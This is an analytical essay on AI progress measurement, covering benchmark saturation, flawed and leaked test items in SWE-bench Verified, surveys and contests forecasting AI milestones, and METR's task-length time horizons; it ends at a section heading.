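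People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Whether ARC-AGI-3 had saturated by September 2026 therefore depends on which harness is used.

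### Why scores flatten near the top

A simple statistical model explains much of the flattening. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place the ability of AI systems and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale and link them to scores with a logistic curve. In its simplest form, the expected score is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A system scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. One more unit of ability raises that score to 73%, but the same unit adds only three points for a system already at 95% and less than two for a system at 1%. If ability rises at a constant rate, scores will therefore barely change at first, then rise quickly, then level off.

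In the full version, Ho and colleagues multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope, which is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are more alike in difficulty. If ability rises by one unit a year, the score takes almost six years to climb from 5% to 95% with a slope of 1, but about two years with a slope of 3. So two benchmarks can take very different amounts of time to saturate even when the same systems improve at the same pace on both.

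In practice, benchmark scores don't span the full range from 0% to 100%. Guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key lower the highest achievable score. Lee estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so even a model that knows every correct answer can't score much above 93%.

Saturation made the slowdown in MMLU progress look larger than it was. The score rose by 14 points a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, a sevenfold slowdown. When the scores are fitted to a logistic curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, ability rose by about 1.1 units a year in the first period and 0.5 in the second, a slowdown of only about twofold. If the true ceiling is 91%, the second figure becomes 0.9 and the slowdown almost disappears. Near the top of a benchmark, a two-point error in the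 ceiling can therefore nearly double the estimated rate of progress.

Real differences between models also become harder to tell from chance. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance. They call a benchmark highly saturated if the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors, and 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they studied met that definition.

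That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjust for benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. On a 500-question test with top scores near 90%, the best model can then lead the fifth by five points and the benchmark still counts as highly saturated. With the full number of questions, the largest lead allowed would be about one point. Using √*n* instead of *n* moved more than 80% of the benchmarks into a different saturation category but left their ranking largely intact. The measure also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can rate a benchmark as saturated even when every model is stuck at a low score.

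Benchmark scores that stall often start rising again. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) sorted 1,079 histories of record scores in computer vision and language processing by shape. In 460 the records kept rising, in 378 they levelled off early, and in 241 they stagnated and then rose sharply. A forecaster who dated saturation from the start of the plateau would have been wrong about many of the last group.

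### Wrong answer keys, leaked questions and training for the test

Scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to be levelling off in early 2026. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The benchmark's 500 problems are bugs that human developers had already fixed in twelve open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model reads a bug report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the program then passes tests that the model cannot see.

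OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed problems. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

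About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could solve them, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a score of 81% would be close to saturation. But according to Agentpedia, Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 475 problems, so the model must have solved at least 57 that the engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible.

Contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, could explain this. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description omitted. A stronger model might sometimes guess such a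 detail without having seen it, so contamination may not account for the whole rise. Either way, the rise from 84% to 95% is poor evidence of better bug fixing.

Keeping the test questions secret makes leaks less likely, but it doesn't stop developers from training models on similar questions. Ott and colleagues warn that when a benchmark is nearly saturated, further gains come increasingly from tuning systems to its peculiarities. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks resist saturation better than public ones, but their sample had only four private ones, so they could easily have missed a benefit.

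These problems shift saturation dates in opposite directions. Wrong answer keys lower scores and may keep a benchmark from ever reaching 100%, while leaks and narrow training make high scores come earlier. The date alone does not show which effect was larger.

### Why benchmark lifetimes look ever shorter

Faster progress is one reason benchmark lifetimes shrink. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI lists 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, so any plausible account of that benchmark must include a large improvement in the models. But lifetimes can also shrink when progress is steady.

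Designers set a benchmark's difficulty by what current models can do. Greg Burnham, head of benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recommends in the group's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that designers try a sample task on an AI agent before building the rest. He recalls that it was once almost too easy to make a benchmark on which models started at zero. Now designers must look harder for tasks that models fail, and they can misjudge how hard those tasks are for models. Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski meant MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild existing programs, to be very hard, but models could do many of its early tasks before it was released.

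If ability rises by one unit a year, a benchmark that starts three units above the best model lasts three years, and one that starts a unit and a half above it lasts eighteen months. A fall in lifetimes from three years to eighteen months could therefore mean that progress has doubled in speed or that designers have halved the margin between the benchmark and the best model. Discarding every question that current models answer correctly can make this margin look larger than it is, because the models then start near zero even if they are close to solving the remaining questions.

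Contextual AI's chart of benchmark scores, which many people have used as evidence of acceleration, has a related weakness. It rescales every benchmark so that the best score at release is −1 and human performance is 0. If humans score 90% on two tests, and the best system at release scores 80% on one and 10% on the other, the two lines are equally tall, although systems have ten points to gain on the first test and eighty on the second. If the starting scores on newer tests are closer to human level, their lines will be steeper even when systems gain points at the same rate.

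The largest distortion may come from leaving out benchmarks that have not yet saturated. A table on the website Live in the Future gives the lifespans of well-known benchmarks, but only those with a known saturation date. This makes recent lifespans look especially short, so lifespans would appear to shrink even if benchmarks were saturating no faster than before. In a list compiled in 2026, a benchmark from 2018 can have any lifespan up to eight years, while one from 2024 can appear only if it lasted about two years or less.

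Suppose that researchers release ten benchmarks at the same time. Four saturate, after 1, 1, 2 and 2 years, and six are still open after 3 years. The average lifetime of the solved benchmarks is 1.5 years. To include the others, a forecaster can assume that open benchmarks saturate at a constant rate and divide the total time that all ten were open by the number of saturations:

(1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 6 × 3)/4 = (6 + 18)/4 = 6 years.

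The 6-year estimate of the mean lifetime is four times as long as the 1.5-year estimate and fits the data much better. With a mean of 1.5 years, only one or two of the ten benchmarks should still be open after three years, compared with six for a mean of 6 years. The estimate is still rough, because four saturations give no more information than four gaps between game wins. The method used for those gaps gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 22 years.

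A constant rate is also a strong assumption, because it gives an open benchmark at 90% the same chance of saturating next year as one at 5%. If all six open benchmarks are at 90%, the true mean is probably well below 6 years, and if they are all at 5%, it could be much longer.

Real benchmarks don't fit a constant saturation rate well. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old. At a constant rate, that implies at least 75% for benchmarks more than five years old, but they found only 54.5%. Newer benchmarks may really saturate faster, because progress is quicker or their margins are smaller. The old benchmarks in the sample may also be unusually durable, because the study included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, and researchers have more reason to keep testing models on a benchmark that still separates them. With 60 benchmarks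 split among three age groups, chance could also explain part of the difference.

Many benchmarks have too few recorded results to show whether they have saturated. Of the 3,765 that Ott and colleagues examined, only 51% had results from three or more dates. Some of the others may have been too hard or too dull, and a few may have been solved without anyone publishing the score. A forecaster who uses only famous benchmarks leaves all of these out.

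### What a saturation date shows

If a benchmark's questions are sound and have not leaked, saturation shows that the best systems can do at least tasks of that format and difficulty. They gained this ability no later than the saturation date, since an earlier model might have succeeded with a better harness. When models solve a benchmark on the day of its release, forecasters learn only that the ability already existed. Burnham considers even that result useful because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

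A model can saturate a benchmark without mastering the job the benchmark is named after. SWE-bench is named after software engineering, but it supplies a description of each bug and automatic tests of the repair. Engineers often have to find out what is wrong, agree with colleagues on what to do and judge whether the result is good. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to check, while much real work is neither. ARC Prize likewise does not regard Astra's near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals.

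High scores carry over to similar tasks. Burnham is confident that models that do well on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, can answer other questions of the same kind, though this doesn't show that they can do all the work of a scientist with a doctorate. Transfer to less similar tasks is patchy. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the five models with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which Anthropic lists as a test of knowledge work, although that is more than twice its predecessor's 17.9%.

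Researchers differ on how much all this damages benchmarks as a record of progress. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Burnham is more optimistic and says that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". On this view, replacing old tests with harder ones is itself a record of progress. Researchers moved from MMLU to HLE because models had learned to answer MMLU's questions, and they would not have needed ARC-AGI-3 if models had still failed at the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles.

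This is a good reply, and it is stronger because some models have taken both the old and new tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.2% on its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and 80.0%. The newer model scored about 6 points higher on the old test and about 11 points higher on the new one, where scores had more room to rise. Researchers can also use these shared results to estimate how much harder the new test is. Ho and colleagues do this for 38 benchmarks and find that benchmark difficulty has risen over time along with model ability.

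The succession of benchmarks shows the direction of progress much better than its pace. Each replacement counts as one step whether the new test is slightly harder or vastly harder, so replacement dates have the same problem of unequal steps as the dates of game wins. Combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index are meant to solve this problem, but they too depend on tests that the best models have not yet saturated, and even METR's set of timed tasks was close to saturation by April 2026. The newest tests are also the hardest to place on a common scale. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve relating capability to score is flat. A forecaster who uses such a test to judge how far AI still has to go may therefore predict dates that are too late.

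## How earlier predictions of milestones turned out

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Kasparov after almost forty years, about four times as long as Simon had predicted. In July 1997, two months after that match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nineteen years later, in about a fifth of the time Hut had suggested.

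People remember these two remarks because they were so wrong, which makes them poor evidence of how well experts usually predict. A fair test needs a list of predictions recorded in advance, with dates and probabilities, and kept whether or not they came true. The longest such list comes from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts began in 2016.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw only a few, so some milestones had as few as 24 respondents. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to.

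AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions from the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a third round, from October 2023, which covered six publication venues and 39 tasks. All three surveys also asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

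| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even odds of machines better at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

Each question came in two wordings. Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. They report the date at which the average curve reaches 50%.

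### Scoring the 2016 list

In February 2023 Patrick Levermore checked the 2016 milestones against public results and judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32, when respondents had expected about 9 (Levermore, 2023). He also computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. They were about right on the overall pace, since their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away (0.27) or 1.5 times as close (0.29).

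Respondents were much worse at picking which milestones would come first. A forecaster who gave all 32 the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Machines had reached four of the eight milestones that respondents had given at least even odds of being reached by then, and six of the other 24. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

Levermore is more impressed, because shuffling the dates among the milestones gave a score of 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. On the other hand, his method rounds most probabilities down, to 10%, 50% or 90%, which makes the respondents look somewhat less accurate than they were.

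| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Even odds by | Status in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not reached |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Reached |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not reached |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | Not reached |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Reached |
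| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Reached |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | Reached |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | Reached |

Milestones in text and code came sooner than the researchers expected, while those in games and robotics came later. Some of the later ones count as late only if the milestone is read strictly. AlphaStar beat a leading StarCraft professional in 2018, but it did not play from video of the screen, and its opponent was not the best in the world. The Angry Birds milestone may be late because no well-funded team tried very hard. The survey was about what a laboratory could do if it chose to, which nobody can determine only from what laboratories did. Levermore allows for such doubts by giving a range of 7 to 15 milestones reached.

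Despite this record, researchers moved most of their predicted dates later. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) compares 18 of the milestones across surveys and finds that the dates for 15 had moved later since 2016. Part of this shift is an artefact, because the later surveys kept asking about tasks that machines had already done, and the fitted curves can only give dates after the survey. A milestone expected in 2020 therefore had to get a later date in the 2022 survey, whatever respondents believed. But only three or four of the 18 had dates that early, so most of the shift was a real change of opinion.

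### Very late dates for automating AI research

The 2016 survey also asked when machines would be able to do four whole occupations. Respondents predicted 10 to 13 years for truck drivers and 31 to 46 for surgeons, depending on where the respondents had studied. For their own occupation, AI researcher, they predicted 80 to 124 years.

Forecasts of when AI researchers would be automated depended heavily on how the question was worded. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that respondents asked to name years gave a median of 50 years for a 50% chance. Those asked to name probabilities gave a median of 10% within 50 years, 1% within 20 and 0% within 10. Respondents were split in half at random, so the two groups presumably held similar beliefs.

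For machines that do every task better than people, the gap between wordings was smaller but still large. In 2023, respondents gave even odds of this within 17 years under one wording and within 34 under the other. The effect was less consistent for narrower milestones. Levermore compared ten of them and found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so the surveys give both equal weight in the headline date, even though the two answers can differ by a factor of two.

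The late dates also conflict with the respondents' other answers. In 2016, the median forecast was 40 years for machines that do every task better than people, but 50 years, under the same wording, for machines that do the work of AI researchers. These forecasts are inconsistent because machines that do every task better than people must also be better at AI research. The question about AI researchers came in a series about particular jobs, and AI Impacts found that people gave much later forecasts when they thought through jobs one by one. The dates of around 2100 for automated AI research in these surveys are therefore largely an effect of the questionnaire.

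In the later surveys, the predicted date for AI researchers had moved earlier, while the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had moved later. The first fixed period, ten years, ended in mid-2026 without full automation of AI research. That outcome is consistent with the answer of 0%, but also with a forecast of 10%.

### Mathematics out of order

The surveys' largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 researchers expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Less than ten years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90.

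In the 2023 survey, these were the tasks that researchers thought would take longest:

| Task | Years to even odds |
|---|---|
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

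The survey's last item gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The researchers surveyed had expected such a result around 2050, but it came three years after the survey, before the wiring of new houses had been automated.

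On a strict reading, the milestone has not been met. The survey required the AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But few people would now argue that AI will need such guidance until 2050. The item about publishable theorems is harder to judge because it requires AI to prove them routinely and choose them itself, which one proof cannot show.

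The respondents seem to have ranked tasks largely by how hard they are for people. Far fewer people could prove the Riemann hypothesis than could learn to wire a house. For a machine, difficulty also depends on how easily the result can be checked. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so arguments could be tested quickly and with little computation. A robot that wires houses has no comparable way to check its work.

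This weakens the case for a late date for automated AI research, because the same population also ranked that job among the last that machines would learn. It does not make a strong case for an early date, because research directions are much harder to check than proofs. The 2023 respondents predicted that machines would write a good machine-learning paper eight years before they solved a long-standing mathematical problem, but the order may well be the reverse.

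### Contests on benchmark scores

Benchmark scores avoid most arguments over whether a milestone has been reached. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
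|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something V2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were close on video, a little too optimistic about altered images, and too pessimistic about both language benchmarks. They had expected a score of about 52% on MATH in June 2025, but the progress they thought would take four years took only one year.

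The flat lower end of the logistic curve explains only part of this. The best score when the contest began was 6.9%. On the logistic scale, going from there to the forecast 12.7% takes about 0.7 units of ability, and going to the actual 50.3% takes 2.6, so ability rose almost four times as much as the forecasters had expected.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Four of its questions concerned MATH, MMLU, the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute scored the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%,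 and domain experts 24.6%.

The Olympiad question had the clearest result. The median superforecaster expected a gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025, which Bengio and colleagues list among the year's main developments.

These failures are not fully independent, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected between 2021 and 2025, and this affected both contests and all the questions about text and mathematics. The six low forecasts are therefore weaker evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI than six unrelated errors would be. Forecasters also had no such bias on altered images, or on the robots and games in the 2016 survey.

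### Two misses on the time horizon

More recent forecasts by specialists have missed in both directions. Two of them concern METR's time horizon, here at 50% reliability.

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought that large increases in training might produce very fast progress that year, perhaps a horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that this had not happened. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical average of around 210 days, but it had not made a very large jump. He cut his probability of full automation of AI R&D by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

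Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend would have given slightly less than 20 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra withdrew her forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) and guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

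No model had yet passed 24 hours when she did this, but she reasonably inferred that ten more months of progress would make 24 far too low. Even at the old pace of a little under two doublings a year, 12 hours in February would become 24 by late summer. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But there was other evidence that agents could do long tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

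Greenblatt's revised forecast also turned out too low, at least at first. He had made the revision after a surprise in the opposite direction. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Counting two weeks as 80 working hours, his forecast implies a horizon of about 4.7 hours in February 2026, just below the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

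These errors look smaller when measured in calendar time than in horizon length. A horizon of 12 hours instead of 4.7 puts AI about 1.4 doublings, or roughly eight months, ahead of Greenblatt's path. The eight-hour horizon he had thought possible by August 2025 arrived about six months after that. When horizons grow this fast, a forecaster can be wrong about their length by a factor of two or three and still have the date right to within a year, provided the growth continues.

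### What results would change forecasters' minds

In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what a given score would lead them to expect, rather than checking whether they could predict scores. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, reports the study.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR defined progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model used twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of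 2018. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

Participants then said how their answers would change if AI reached particular levels by 2027. One was scoring above humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long machine-learning research tasks. Neither group thought this would be very informative, because many participants already expected it.

Forecasters learn most from milestones they do not expect, because learning of a result that had probability *q* can raise the probability of another event from *p* to at most *p*/*q*. For example, someone who gives RE-Bench an 80% chance of being beaten by 2027, and rapid acceleration an 8% chance, can raise the second estimate to at most 10% when RE-Bench is beaten.

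The superforecasters' median rose more, from 8% to 18%, if they assumed that AI had passed a harder test by doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. By the same formula, someone who moves from 8% to 18% can have given that result at most a 44% chance. The experts' median moved only from 20% to 20.5%, too small a change to be meaningful with eight experts. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups, but nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters.

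The experts reacted much more strongly to a hypothetical in which a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers than to any hypothetical score. Most of the experts then thought threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained doubtful.

METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny and unrepresentative, some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. The superforecasters' lower figure also merits somewhat less weight because superforecasters did worse than experts on every AI question in the earlier tournament.

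### From good scores to a date for automated research

Someone who could predict benchmark scores perfectly would still have much left to estimate when forecasting automated AI research. Assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, Greenblatt expected AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about four years after his forecast, in 2029. He then allowed around two more years for AI to become able to do all research engineering, and another three months to a year and a half for the rest of AI research. This puts full automation between late 2031 and early 2033. The last two steps make up about 40% of the forecast period, and he estimated them by judgement because no benchmark has a trend for them.

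There is also no good evidence that people who predict scores well are better at the later steps. Levermore looked for evidence on whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones and found none. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's early questions and their views on long-run risk, so the early results could not show whose long-run views were better.

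Short-range and long-range forecasts have not moved together. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also responded in 2016. They expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, at least fifteen years earlier than before, and expected many other milestones sooner, but their date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey had altered many questions, including the definition of human-level machine intelligence, so some of the contrast may be due to wording. In the 2023 survey, which kept the wording unchanged, forecasts for specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for machines that do every task better than humans moved thirteen years earlier.

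Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first masters coding and then gradually takes over research. The interviewees disagreed more about when this would happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Some of the agreement may reflect who was interviewed, since the interviewers looked partly for people who had written about self-improving AI, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part.

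Predictions about the researchers' own work varied just as widely. In Epoch AI's 2024 *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the most optimistic participants expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain descriptions within five years, which could automate half or more of their work. One pessimist called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Both sides could accept the same benchmark forecast and still disagree about automation, because they differed on how much of a researcher's work the benchmarks cover.

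Cotra's revision shows that a forecast of a benchmark result can change a lot while the forecast of automated AI research stays about the same. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of the year. In February she raised her forecast of the time horizon more than fourfold, and she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out automation soon. She kept her probability of full automation at about 10% because she thought research also needs judgement and creativity, at which AI still seemed worse than human researchers.

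## Measuring progress by task length and by combined benchmark scores

Lists of game wins and saturated benchmarks have no common unit for the progress between entries. METR and Epoch AI have each tried to supply one. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of human work. Epoch AI estimates one score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Both plot these measurements against the models' release dates, so nobody has to decide which test counts as a milestone.

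### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours.

| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
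| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

Professionals with about five years' experience on average did most of the tasks while being timed. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on researchers' estimates.

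An AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, the same shape that links ability to benchmark scores, to the results:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which p is 50%. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/β), which gets closer to *h* as β increases. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about two hours.

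Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to correct some misreadings of the term "time horizon". The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

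### The doubling time since 2019

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. A later version of the paper includes OpenAI's o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, which suggested that growth had sped up in 2024.

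METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, revised the task suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, bringing the total to 228. METR also measured 14 models again. The doubling time now depended on which models and tasks went into the fit.

| Models in the fit | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

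The top row hardly changes, partly because METR could not rerun the oldest models and reused their old estimates. In the other rows, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. The estimates for older models fell and most of those for newer ones rose, which made the trend steeper. On the old suite, the horizon grew from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5. That is four doublings in 21 months, or one about every five months. On the new suite, the horizon for the same two models grew from 3.6 to 214 minutes, which is almost six doublings, or one about every three and a half months.

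METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so track a slightly different trend. METR chose them without a strict rule. Lists of game wins have a more serious version of this problem, because adding or dropping an entry could make an acceleration appear or disappear. In METR's data, the choice of tasks changes how fast the horizon grows, but it grows quickly on either suite.

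*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling about every 110 days, which is slower than METR's own figure of 89 days and almost the same as the figure for models since 2024 on the original suite.

Whether the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. A company can increase spending on it quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budget. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*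 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

### When the suite ran out of hard tasks

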